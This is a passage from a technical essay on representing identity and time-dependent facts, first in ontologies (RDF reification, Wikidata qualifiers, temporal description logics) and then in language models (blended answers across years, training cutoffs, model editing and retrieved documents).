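Many matching programs still depend heavily on labels. In one test, each item to match was a statement that a drug has a certain effect on people with a certain gene. These statements had no labels, and the program LogMap found no matches between them. When the organisers added labels, LogMap found matches, but changing the drugs and genes in the statements made no difference to its answers.

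Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, used a language model to judge only the pairs that LogMap could not classify with confidence. The prompt gave each class's name, synonyms and wider class, and the model decided whether the two classes meant the same thing. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 82% of the correct pairs and rejected 73% of the wrong ones. Its answers affected the final matches about as much as those of a simulated expert who errs 20% of the time. Across nine tasks, average precision rose from 0.811 to 0.851, but recall fell slightly, so F1 rose only from 0.737 to 0.749. A current model would probably judge better, since Gemini 2.5 Flash is old and inexpensive, but no model used this way could recover correct pairs that LogMap never proposed.

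The "alveolus epithelium" of a mouse and the "Alveolar_Epithelium" of a human mean the same thing to a biologist comparing species. In OWL, they aren't equivalent, because equivalent classes must have the same members and no piece of lung tissue belongs to both a mouse and a human. Whether to match them depends on the intended use, which even a better model can't infer from the two names.

### Whether graded similarity avoids the decision

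Embeddings give a degree of similarity instead of a yes or no, and Durusau proposes building uncertainty about identity into data from the start. In practice, many programs compare the similarity with a threshold, which turns it back into a yes or no. Similarity may also be higher between two different facts than between two wordings of the same fact. In *Towards Ontologically Grounded and Language-Agnostic Knowledge Graphs*, Saba (2023) embedded the triple (RogerWaters, LivesIn, London). Its similarity was 0.93 to the same triple with "Chelsea" instead of "London", but only 0.89 to the triple with "PlaceOfResidence" instead of "LivesIn". Any threshold that accepts the reworded fact therefore also accepts the different one.

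Saba made each embedding by adding three vectors, so a better method might avoid this error. He proposes building every graph from a small fixed set of relations, but accepts that this works only if everybody uses the same set.

Finding a good threshold is also hard. In the 2025 evaluation, the program Matcha matched ontologies about recycling and materials, and all the matches with its highest confidence score were wrong. Discarding matches with scores below 0.9 raised its precision from 0.149 to 0.459 without losing any correct ones. But the organisers found that threshold by using the answer key, which people matching new ontologies don't have.

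A system also can't treat similarity scores directly as probabilities of identity. If a and b are the same with probability 0.9, and so are b and c, then a and c must be the same with probability at least 0.8, because both identities hold at least that often. But a can easily be similar to b, and b to c, while a is very unlike c. A system that stores real probabilities has to keep them consistent across whole clusters, so it still has to deal with transitivity.

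For some purposes nobody ever needs a final answer. A search engine can rank pages about both Santiagos and let the reader choose. Other uses force a decision, but the right threshold depends on the costs. Suppose two hospital records belong to the same patient with probability p, a wrong merger costs a, and a missed merger costs b. Merging has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)a < pb, which means

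p > a / (a + b).

If wrongly merging two records is as harmful as wrongly keeping them separate, the hospital should merge them when p, the probability that they belong to the same patient, is above 0.5. If a wrong merger is nine times as harmful, p has to be above 0.9. Keeping the records separate and storing p lets the hospital use one threshold for counting patients and another for treating them, whereas with a sameAs link it would have to use the same answer for both. But if only one record lists a penicillin allergy, a doctor about to prescribe penicillin still has to decide whether the allergy belongs to this patient.

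## Recording when a fact holds in an ontology

Grover Cleveland was president of the United States from 1885 to 1889 and again from 1893 to 1897. A triple has places for Cleveland, a relation and the presidency, but not for a date. An RDF graph is a set of triples and can't contain duplicates, so it holds (Cleveland, position, president) only once, even though he served two separate terms.

Suppose an editor adds the four years as facts about Cleveland himself. A query for his periods in office then pairs every start with every end:

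| Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1885 | 1889 | correct |
| 1893 | 1897 | correct |
| 1885 | 1897 | wrong, because Benjamin Harrison was president in 1890 |
| 1893 | 1889 | impossible |

A program can sort the years and match them in order only if they all belong to the presidency. Cleveland was also governor of New York from 1883 to 1885, and those years would join the same list. In *A General Methodology for Equipping Ontologies With Time*, Krieger gives the example of Christopher Gent, who chaired Vodafone until July 2003 and GlaxoSmithKline from January 2005. Attaching both periods to Gent allows four combinations of company and period, two of which are false.

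### Six ways to attach the dates

Each pair of dates needs something to attach to that stands for a single term of office. Krieger and Declerck, in *An OWL Ontology for Biographical Knowledge*, list nine ways to rewrite a dated fact. Here are six common methods, including one from the new version of RDF, applied to Cleveland's two terms:

| Method | What the dates attach to | Triples | What a query has to do |
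|---|---|---|---|
| Classic reification | a description of the statement | 13 | find descriptions with the right subject, relation and object |
| Intermediate node | the term of office | 10 | go through the term to reach the office |
| Coined relation | a relation that occurs in one triple | 8 | search for special versions of "position" |
| Named graphs | a graph that contains one triple | 6 | look inside each graph, then find its dates |
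| Time slices | a period of Cleveland's life | 10 | go from Cleveland to his slices |
| RDF 1.2 | a "reifier" | 7 | find the reifiers of the triple |

The counts include a triple stating the class of each new node if the usual pattern has such a triple. For classic reification and RDF 1.2, they also include the plain triple (Cleveland, position, president).

Classic reification uses a node to represent a statement. Four triples record that node S1 is a statement and give its subject, relation and object. Two more give its dates, and a second node describes Cleveland's second term in the same way. The method has been part of RDF since the first drafts, but KGC's *RDF 1.2 Status Report* (2026), a conference talk, calls it unpopular because it is cumbersome and nobody properly defined its semantics. Under W3C's *RDF 1.2 Semantics* (2026), the vocabulary still has no special logical meaning.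 A reasoner can't conclude from this description that Cleveland was president, so somebody has to add the plain triple as well.

An intermediate node gives Cleveland's first term its own identifier, T1, as the flight from Santiago to Arica had. Cleveland's "position" is now T1, and T1 has an office, a start and an end. Wikidata uses a similar structure when it exports statements as RDF. The method is easy to understand, but it breaks the ontology's existing rules. A rule that classifies anyone whose position is president as a head of state no longer applies to Cleveland, because his position is T1. If the ontology also has a rule that every position is an office, a reasoner will wrongly conclude that T1 is an office.

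New nodes can also stop a reasoner from finishing. In Krieger and Declerck's example, a rule makes marriage symmetric, and the reasoner starts with a node for Tony Blair's marriage to Cherie Booth. From that it creates a node for Booth's marriage to Blair, then another for Blair's marriage to Booth, and so on without end, because every node is new. Building each node's name from its contents, such as "Booth, from 1980", prevents this. The third node then has the same name as the first, so the reasoner stops.

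Creating a separate relation for each term of office keeps more of the old rules working. The graph contains (Cleveland, position1, president), and another triple makes position1 a special case of position. A reasoner can then derive (Cleveland, position, president) and apply the usual rules to it, though the conclusions have no dates. However, a million dated facts need a million relations.

Named graphs separate the two terms by putting the same triple in two graphs, G1 and G2, and dating the graphs. Facts that share a period can share a graph, so one pair of dates could cover a president's whole cabinet. But W3C does not require a graph's name to stand for the graph. The name might stand for a person the graph describes, and then a start date could be a date of birth. Many stores also use graph names to record sources, and each named graph has only one name.

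Time slices come from a philosophical view on which a person extends through time as well as space, so that Cleveland from 1885 to 1889 is a part of Cleveland. In Chris Welty and Richard Fikes's version of 2006, the presidency would have slices too, which raises the count from 10 triples to 18. Their version also complicates the rules. "Only companies have chief executives" becomes "only slices of companies have chief executives". Krieger avoids this by treating the ontology's existing classes as classes of slices, so the rules can stay as they are. Either way, a query that counts presidents has to follow the slices back to whole people, or it will count Cleveland twice. (The official numbering does count him twice, as the 22nd and 24th president.)

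### Triple terms in RDF 1.2

RDF 1.2 lets a whole triple be the object of another triple. To record Cleveland's first term, an editor creates a reifier, R1, and adds three triples:

- (R1, reifies, (Cleveland, position, president))
- (R1, start, 1885)
- (R1, end, 1889)

*Foundation of triple terms and reification* (Champin, Franconi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton, who married each other twice. Each marriage has its own reifier, an identifier linked to the triple that states they were married. One reifier has the dates 1964 to 1974 and the other 1975 to 1976. If a sameAs link joins two identifiers for Burton, either can be used inside the reified triple, and each marriage keeps its dates.

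Using a triple as a term does not assert it. A graph can record that John believes the moon is made of cheese without asserting that it is. The editor therefore has to decide whether to add the plain triple about Cleveland. Adding it lets existing queries and rules work, but they then treat his presidency as a fact with no time limits. Leaving it out avoids that claim and keeps the graph to six triples, but a program that looks for presidents in the ordinary way won't find him.

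RDF 1.2 doesn't remove this dilemma, because it doesn't define how the dates affect whether a statement is true. W3C deliberately left the meaning of "reifies" general, so that a reifier can stand for a belief, an event, a situation or a source's statement. In one of Champin and colleagues' examples, the reifier is a wedding certificate with a wedding date of 1975 and a printing date of 2020. Nothing in RDF distinguishes the date that affects the marriage from the date that affects only the certificate. No rule in RDF 1.2 makes (Cleveland, position, president) false in 1890 either. Somebody has to define "start" and "end" as limits on when the statement is true, and write software that applies the definition.

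The data model and semantics became Candidate Recommendations on 7 April 2026, the stage at which W3C gathers experience from implementers. At least two independent programs must pass each test of the semantics before the semantics can advance. Minutes of W3C's *RDF and SPARQL Working Group* (2026) from 13 August show members still setting up a place to collect implementation reports and working through issues they wanted to settle before more documents reached the candidate stage. W3C's *RDF & SPARQL Working Group Charter* (2025) gives the group until the end of April 2027.

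### The cost in storage and speed

Krieger and Declerck prefer to give up triples and store the dates as two extra arguments, as temporal databases do. Each of Cleveland's terms then becomes a single record, such as (Cleveland, position, president, 1885, 1889). In Krieger and Declerck's example of the Blairs' marriage, using an intermediate node takes five triples and about three times as much memory as one such record.

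The difference is larger for rules. With extra arguments, a rule that detects when somebody has two different salaries at the same time needs five conditions and one conclusion, plus a test that the periods overlap. With intermediate nodes, it needs 13 conditions and five conclusions. Krieger and Declerck report that in Krieger's measurements from 2012 and 2014, queries and inference were both several orders of magnitude faster with extra arguments than with the other methods.

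Krieger designed the reasoner that uses these extra arguments, so the comparison is not independent. The size of the gap also depends on how well a program handles triples. In 2015 Daniel Hernández, Aidan Hogan and Markus Krötzsch loaded Wikidata into five database engines using classic reification, intermediate nodes, coined relations and named graphs. No method was best in every engine, but coined relations tended to perform badly because engines are usually built for a small number of relations.

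Reasoning can be decidable, meaning that a program can always reach an answer, even when relations have three or more places. Champin and colleagues show the marriage example in DLR, a decidable description logic that allows such relations. Krieger's argument that OWL allows only two-place relations so that reasoning remains decidable therefore overstates the need for the restriction. OWL relations lack a place for a date because of the design W3C chose, and every method in the table for working around this limit has some drawback.

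### Wikidata's qualifiers and missing dates

Wikidata had a practical solution long before RDF 1.2. Each statement has its own identifier and can have qualifiers, so Cleveland can have two statements with the same relation and value but different start and end times. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* found 1,357 relations that legitimately serve as qualifiers, of which 41 appear on more than a million statements each and 579 appear on fewer than a hundred.

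*Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* sorts the 300 most important qualifiers into four groups:

| Group | What the qualifiers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | limit when, where or for which part a statement holds | Peoria had 190,985 people on 1 April 2020 |
| Uncertainty | show how sure or precise a statement is | Rome was founded in about 753 BCE |
| Structure | complete a value that makes little sense alone | a star's brightness, with the filter used to measure it |
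| Additional information | add details without changing the meaning | Jimmy Carter was the 39th president |

Qualifiers supply context in less than 10% of their uses, although earlier work had suggested that many qualifiers, and perhaps most, do so. This matters when a program simplifies the data. It can safely drop "39th" from Carter's statement, but if it drops the date from Peoria's population, the result may soon be false.

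A program also can't assume that every date limits when a statement holds. Plato's date of birth has the qualifiers "earliest date" (428 BCE) and "latest date" (427 BCE), which mean he was born sometime in that interval. The publication date on a statement about version 1.7.2 of the program Terraform is when that version was published. Only 148 of the 300 qualifiers have a description that explains their use as qualifiers, so editors often have to learn what they mean from examples.

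Statements without dates are harder still. Here are three cases from the study:

| Statement | What the missing date means |
|---|---|
| where the 1969 Woodstock festival took place | the fact can't change |
| the Eiffel Tower has three floors | it has been true for the tower's whole life so far |
| the Aletsch Glacier is 900 metres thick | it is true now, but may not have been true before or stay true |

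The data looks the same in each case, but people can tell the cases apart because they know that festivals don't move after they end and that glaciers melt. Under the open-world assumption, there is a fourth possibility, that the fact has definite dates that nobody has entered.

A missing end date causes the same problem. If Cleveland's second term had a start date but no end date, a program could conclude that he is still in office. Krieger and Declerck ended the Blairs' marriage on 8 May 2015 in their data, because they wrote the example that day. This avoids claiming anything about the future, but the end date has to be updated every day to stay current. Wikidata lets editors mark a value as unknown or as nonexistent. Where they have done so, a program can tell a marriage that ended on an unknown date from one that hasn't ended.

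### Valid time and recording time

The years 1885 and 1889 give the valid time of Cleveland's first term, the period during which the fact was true in the world. The time at which somebody entered the fact in the store is its recording time. Suppose that in 2013 an editor typed 1888 as the end of the term by mistake, and another editor corrected it in 2015:

| Valid time | In the store from | In the store until |
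|---|---|---|
| 1885–1888 | 2013 | 2015 |
| 1885–1889 | 2015 | now |

A historian who wants to know when Cleveland was president needs only the second row, but someone investigating why an article from 2014 has the wrong year needs the first. If the correction overwrites the old date, the investigator can't tell whether the article's writer misread the store or copied it accurately. Keeping the old record matters more for a hospital, which may have to show what its doctors could have known about a patient's allergy on the day they prescribed a drug.

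Valid time and recording time also require different updates. When a president leaves office, the editor keeps the statement and adds an end date to its valid time. When a statement turns out never to have been true, the editor ends its recording time. If the editor deletes the triple in both cases, the store no longer records the difference between a former president and someone who never held the office.

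RDF itself represents neither valid time nor recording time. W3C describes its data model as atemporal, so a graph is a static snapshot, and adding a triple produces a different graph. A store can preserve recording time by keeping dated snapshots as named graphs, and can use reifiers for valid time. This works, but each query then has to specify both a valid-time period and which snapshot to use.

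### Drawing conclusions from dated facts

A reasoner can handle many dated facts with one extra step. Cleveland married Frances Folsom in 1886 and remained married to her until he died in 1908. Suppose an ontology has the rule that a president's wife is First Lady. If T₁ is the period of the presidency and T₂ the period of the marriage, the dated rule is:

(x, position, president) during T₁ and (x, wife, y) during T₂ give (y, role, First Lady) during T₁ ∩ T₂, provided the periods overlap.

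The overlap runs from the later start to the earlier end. This correctly gives 1886 to 1889 for the first term and 1893 to 1897 for the second. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* proposes this general form for rules over Wikidata, and Krieger and Declerck use the same calculation.

Dates also prevent some false conclusions. If an ontology allows a country at most one president and its facts have no dates, a reasoner that finds Cleveland and Harrison will conclude that they are the same man, as it did with Chile and Spain. With dates, the rule applies only if their terms overlap. The designer still has to decide whether a period includes its end date. Harrison took over from Cleveland on 4 March 1889, and if both terms include that day, the false conclusion returns. Designers usually include the start of each period and exclude its end.

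Other steps depend on what the relation means. Someone who was president from 1885 to 1889 was also president throughout 1887, but someone who earned $200,000 over those four years did not earn $200,000 in 1887. Merging adjacent periods causes similar problems. Barack Obama's terms ran from 2009 to 2013 and from 2013 to 2017. A program can merge them to check whether he was president in 2014, but it will get the wrong answer if it then counts his terms. Krieger and Declerck therefore leave merging to custom rules for each relation. They also advise against storing every shorter period that follows from a longer one, because the reasoner might never finish listing them.

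### Where reasoning about time becomes undecidable

In these examples only the facts have dates, and the rules hold at all times. Some rules need to refer to time, such as the rule that every former president was president at some earlier time. Temporal description logics can express such rules by combining the logics behind OWL with operators such as "at the next moment", "at some later time" and "always".

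Some combinations of temporal and description logics are undecidable, as first-order logic is. In 2007 Alessandro Artale and colleagues proved this for a temporal version of EL, a deliberately simple description logic that large medical ontologies use. Their result applies when class descriptions can use temporal operators, the ontology can contain arbitrary subclass rules, and some relations are rigid, meaning they never change. "Biological mother of" is rigid, unlike "employer of".

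Rigid relations make reasoning undecidable in the temporal version of ALC, a richer description logic with "not" and "every". A rigid relation can link things in a row, each to the next. The things can represent the cells of a computer's memory, and their classes at a given moment can represent the cells' contents. Temporal rules then determine each cell's next contents from its current contents and those of its neighbours, so each moment represents one step of a program. The ontology can be written so that it is consistent exactly when the program runs forever. A reasoner that could always detect inconsistency could then always tell whether a program will stop, which Turing proved impossible. The links have to be rigid because if a cell's neighbours could change between moments, the rules would no longer reproduce the program's steps. Without rigid relations, reasoning in temporal ALC is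 decidable.

Designers can also keep rigid relations and give up other features. In 2014 Artale and three colleagues published a family of temporal logics based on DL-Lite, a description logic for querying large databases. A DL-Lite rule can apply to anyone who holds a position, but it can't be limited to people who hold a particular kind of position, which makes it hard to pass information along a chain of related things. The most expressive logic in the family is still undecidable, but reasoning in the simplest ones takes only polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate as the ontology grows.

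Putting dates only on the facts takes even less computation. Claudio Gutierrez, Carlos Hurtado and Alejandro Vaisman showed in 2007 that adding periods of validity to RDF does not raise the complexity of entailment. An ontology can therefore represent Cleveland's two terms and draw correct conclusions from them while staying far from the undecidable cases. However, this approach treats the ontology's classes and rules as permanent, although definitions also change.

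The theorem rules out a complete reasoner for certain rich languages, but few knowledge graphs use languages that rich. For most of them, the larger burden is rewriting rules and queries to take account of dates, and finding those dates. A better format could reduce the rewriting, but someone would still have to find each date, such as when the Aletsch Glacier was 900 metres thick.

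## Facts that change in trained language models

A language model accepts a date anywhere in a sentence, so it doesn't need the extra nodes that an ontology uses to record the dates of Grover Cleveland's terms. But most text doesn't state when its facts hold. Articles from 2021 and 2025 may name different people as "the chief executive" of the same company, and a model's training text usually includes both names without the articles' publication dates.

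### How training blends answers from different years

If a phrase continues with one name in 80% of the training text and with another in 20%, the average training loss (−log p) is lowest when the model gives the two names probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. For a question q without a date, the probability of an answer a therefore tends towards

P(a | q) = Σ P(t | q) · P(a | q, t),

where the sum runs over the dates t at which people wrote the text, P(t | q) is the share of the relevant text that comes from date t, and P(a | q, t) is how often the text from that date gives the answer a.

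Suppose the chief executive of an invented company, Adams, hands over to Baker on 1 July 2025, and the training text ends in December 2025. The text names the chief executive 1,000 times:

| Written in | Adams | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 150 | 0 |
| 2022 | 170 | 0 |
| 2023 | 180 | 0 |
| 2024 | 200 | 0 |
| January to June 2025 | 100 | 0 |
| July to December 2025 | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 820 | 180 |

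A model that matched these totals would give Adams a probability of 0.82 and Baker 0.18, even though Baker has had the job for six months and coverage doubled after the change. If coverage continued at the new rate, Baker's total would not equal Adams's until the end of 2027. Adding "in December 2025" to the question shifts the model's prediction toward the last row, where Baker's share is 90%, if the model has learned to connect that date with that text.

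A trained model's answers don't exactly follow how often each answer appears in its training text. A question may be worded more like recent text than old text, and later training on conversations can favour current answers. But the basic effect is well known. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) called it averaging, and gave the example of the basketball player LeBron James, who plays for the Cavaliers in some articles and the Lakers in others.

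*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,746 changes of office from Wikidata, such as new heads of state and chief executives. When the question had no date, each model ranked the former holder above the new one in 53% to 54% of cases. Some of these models may never have learned the new name, so the researchers then kept only the cases in which a model gave it a reasonable probability when the question included a date. In 4.1% to 10.3% of those, the model ranked the new holder higher with a date and the former holder higher without one. For Llama 3.1 8B, such cases make up only about one in eight of those in which it ranked the former holder higher without a date. In the rest, either the new name was too improbable or adding a date did not help.

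A short date prefix restored the new name in 61% to 81% of the blended cases. Success was likely because a case counted as blended only if a similar date had already reversed the model's preference, but the failures show that a small change in the date's wording can bring back the old name. An instruction to give the most up-to-date fact worked in only 15% to 42% of cases. A classifier that used a model's vectors to predict which questions had this problem did little better than chance.

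### Effective training cutoffs

Developers often publish a training cutoff, the date after which a model's training text contains little or nothing, but the model's knowledge may effectively end earlier. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages and measured which versions each model predicted best. The open model RedPajama was best at predicting versions from mid-2019, although its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in that data came from versions from before 2023. Web crawls contain many old copies of pages, and programs that remove duplicates miss copies with small differences.

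Developers can shift this average. The Pile, another collection of training text, includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on the Pile predicted the versions from that month best.

A model can also have more than one effective cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events to find dates after which their answers became abruptly worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates, February 2023 and December 2024, while its developer stated a cutoff of January 2025. Its average score out of 2 was 1.25 before the first date, 0.93 between the two, and 0.05 after the second. Refusals, which also lower the score, rose from 29% to 47% to 95% over the same periods, so part of the decline may come from training the model to decline questions about recent events. Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. OpenAI's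 GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, while OpenAI stated July 2024 and the test indicated September 2023.

For newer models, the stated dates are closer to the measured ones. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month about financial facts that became public in that month. They then found the first month in which a model's accuracy had fallen to its later, lower level:

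| Model | Stated cutoff | Accuracy reaches lower level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

A model can have gaps in its knowledge of the period before its cutoff, even when the cutoff is accurate. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to decline in October 2025, eight months before it reached the lower level. The date also varied by subject, from March 2026 for market movements to August 2026 for economic policy. People keep writing about an event for years, so a model has seen the least text about the months just before its cutoff, as with Baker's first six months.

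### How often recent models give outdated answers

A model's wrong answer about a changing fact may be outdated, or it may never have been right. To distinguish the two, Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, asked for 880 values in Norwegian law, such as tax rates and age limits, each on a stated date. The answers were then compared with earlier values of the same provision. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right value 46.7% of the time, an outdated one 6.5% of the time, and some other wrong value 46.4% of the time. Most of those other wrong values appear nowhere in the provision's recorded history. For obscure numbers, then, outdated answers are a much smaller problem than invented ones. The test misses some outdated answers, because in 219 items the previous value was the same as the right one.

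In a second run with eight models, outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for values that took effect after a model's cutoff. But when Nicolaysen counted only the most recent different value as outdated, so that each question in both groups had only one possible outdated answer, the gap shrank to 3.9 points and could have been due to chance.

Changes in better-known facts cause clearer errors. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes evolveQA, a 2025 test based on time-stamped reports from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization. Accuracy was 6% to 31% lower on facts that had changed. Models often wrote an outdated answer even though they chose the current one from a list, as we would expect if their weights contained both answers.

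*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that every model tested, including GPT-5, was less accurate on more recent guidelines. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) compared old and recent reversals of medical advice. Twelve models were nearly always right about advice that had changed years before their training. On recent reversals, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 87% of the time and GPT-4o 76%, although the recent questions may also have been harder.

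### How a model applies a date

If weights can contain both Adams and Baker, some part of the computation must connect a date in the question with the right name. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the parts responsible. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which calculate attention in parallel with different weights. In Llama 2 7B, two heads mattered for facts with dates but not for permanent facts, such as the colour inside a fruit.

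Setting the output of these two heads to zero reduced the average probability of the right answer from 29.7% to 25.6% for dated facts, but only from 61.8% to 61.7% for permanent ones. In the smaller Phi-3-mini, disabling one head reduced the probability for dated facts from 35.4% to 26.0%. The model often switched to a name from another year, especially around changes of office. The heads also responded when the prompt referred to 2004 as the year of the Athens Olympics, so they don't just detect digits. Most of the ability to answer remained without them, which suggests they help to apply a date but don't store the dated facts.

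Hossain and colleagues intervened at a different point. They ran a model on the same question with and without a date, then copied one layer's vector at the last token from the dated run into the undated run. At the most effective layer, this changed the answer from the old holder to the new one in 72% to 85% of blended cases. The layers where this worked were in the upper part of each model, so both names remain possible answers until late in the computation.

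### Training on dated text

The obvious remedy for averaging is to give the model the date of each text. Dhingra and colleagues trained models on news from 2010 to 2018 and put a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each example. They tested the models on statements whose answers change, such as which team a footballer plays for. The scores are F1, in percent:

| Training | 2010–2018 | 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
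| All years together, no dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| A separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| All years together, with year prefixes | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The gains were small. The model without dates did worst on facts that lasted less than five years, as the averaging explanation predicts. The year prefix also let a model learn from new articles in a thirtieth of the training steps needed to retrain from scratch, without losing older facts.

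Later researchers built time into the network. *Temporal Attention for Language Models* (2022) made the attention calculation depend on the date of the text. *TiMoE* (2025) combined networks trained on different periods and switched off any trained on periods after the question's date. TiMoE was about 3% more accurate than ordinary models of similar size.

Some researchers train a separate model for each year, using only text from that year or earlier. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) produced 26 such models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024, and *SciTBERT* (2026) does the same for scientific papers and patents. These models let researchers test predictions about the past without knowledge of later events affecting the results. They don't prevent averaging across years, because a model for 2015 still combines text from that year and all earlier ones.

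All these methods need a date for every text, and the date of writing may not match the period the text describes. An article from 2020 about Cleveland's first term would lead a model to associate him with 2020. Wikidata's qualifiers raise a similar problem, since a publication date doesn't show when a statement is true.

### Editing a fact in the weights

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have tried to change single facts in its weights. The most common approach first locates the part of the computation that matters most for the fact. To replace Adams with Baker, a program runs the model on "The chief executive of the company is" and finds the position and layer where changing a vector most affects the answer. The position is often the last token of the company's name.

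Let W be a table of weights in that layer, and let k be the vector that enters it. The program searches for an output m that would make the model answer "Baker". It then changes W to W + Δ so that k produces m. The simplest change that does this is

Δ = (m − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying Δ by k gives m − Wk, which is exactly the correction needed. Δ is called a rank-one update because it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. For any other input k′, the output of the table changes by

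(kᵀk′ / kᵀk) · (m − Wk).

An input perpendicular to k is unaffected, and one with an overlap of 0.3 gets 30% of the correction. Ideally, only rewordings of the question overlap with k. If other facts about the company also overlap, the edit changes them too. ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, reduces this problem by accounting for the inputs that the table usually receives. Its successor, MEMIT, makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers.

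Researchers usually test whether an edit works, whether it carries over to rewordings, and whether it leaves unrelated answers alone. Reported success rates were about 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that much of this success came from the test. It supplied the correct earlier words of the answer as the model wrote, and it ignored everything after the length of the right answer. When the edited models had to write and finish their own answers, six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama 2 7B. Here are the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent:

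| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (further training) | 100.0 | 56.0 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE (adds a separate memory) | 99.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 100.0 |
| WISE (adds a separate memory) | 91.0 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

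Some failures after a single edit are in the form of the answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. The damage after 1,000 successive edits is much more serious, and Wikidata receives far more than 1,000 changes a day. Making all the edits in one batch helped MEMIT, but no method exceeded 30% at any batch size.

### Edits and implied facts

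An edit that passes the usual test may still have changed little more than which words follow a name. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to say that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods they tried failed on negated sentences like this one. Success also dropped sharply when the models had to judge whether the edited statement was true or false. The true-or-false result is stronger evidence than the negation result, because small models often mishandle "not" even in facts they learned normally.

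Changing one fact also changes others. If Baker was born in Leeds, the answer to "Where was the company's chief executive born?" should now be Leeds. A query to a knowledge graph returns Leeds as soon as an editor changes the chief executive, because it looks up the chief executive first and then that person's birthplace. According to *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), an edited model may retrieve Baker in too late a layer to look up his birthplace. Writing the edit into several layers raised accuracy on such two-step questions by 15.5 points, from about 16% to about 32%.

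*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports further progress on questions that combine two to four facts, with scores 9.4% higher than the best earlier method's. But the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, and all the methods compared were given a list of the other facts in each chain that had to change. In an ontology, a reasoner works out what follows from a change without needing such a list.

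### Documents supplied with the question

A program can put a current document in the prompt, usually after a search, instead of changing the model's weights. The document may contradict what the model learned in training, and early experiments differed widely on which prevails. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In the 2021 experiment, models kept to their trained answer 47% of the time. In the 2024 experiment, they followed the document 96% of the time. The 2021 experiment had swapped one name for another in a passage, while the 2024 experiment used fluent passages supporting the new answer. The quality of the evidence can explain the difference in results.

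Language models make a mistake when they follow an outdated document. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with advice, laws and software instructions that were once correct. A single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. With no instruction to trust the document, outdated text overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. The models followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time, so they could use documents but were poor at deciding when to ignore them.

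In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date of the question, so that the advice was in force in one version and superseded in the other. The dates alone made little difference to the models' answers. When the prompt also gave the date the advice stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less. This is good evidence for recording valid time explicitly, as ontologies can, because a publication date left the models to work out whether the advice still applied.

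Search results may also contradict each other. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) separates disagreements caused by old information from differences of opinion. The newest source is usually the best one for the number of known planets outside the solar system, but a newer article on whether fasting helps people with diabetes may simply disagree with an older one. Always favoring recent documents would treat both cases the same way. Ahmed and colleagues' program, which ranks documents by relevance, date and signs of replacement, reduced the errors from outdated text by only 4.6 to 10 points, and only when the dates were reliable.

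*How often do Answers Change?* (2026) found that context improved answers to questions whose answers change, but often made answers to stable questions worse. Adding documents to every question is therefore not a safe default either.

### Correcting a fact in a store and in a model

Once an editor of a dated knowledge graph records that Baker has taken over from Adams, every later query can use the new statement. A language model has no single record that a developer can change. If the developer trains it on newer text, the old sentences still affect what it learns unless the developer removes or outweighs them. An edit to the model may miss facts that follow from the change, and a document with the new fact corrects an answer only when a program supplies it for that question. The developer can check a correction only by asking the model questions, and it may still answer "Adams" when a question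 is worded differently.

Better editing methods may reduce the side effects, but editing is difficult because the model uses the same weights for many facts. Anyone who needs one authoritative record has to keep it outside the weights.

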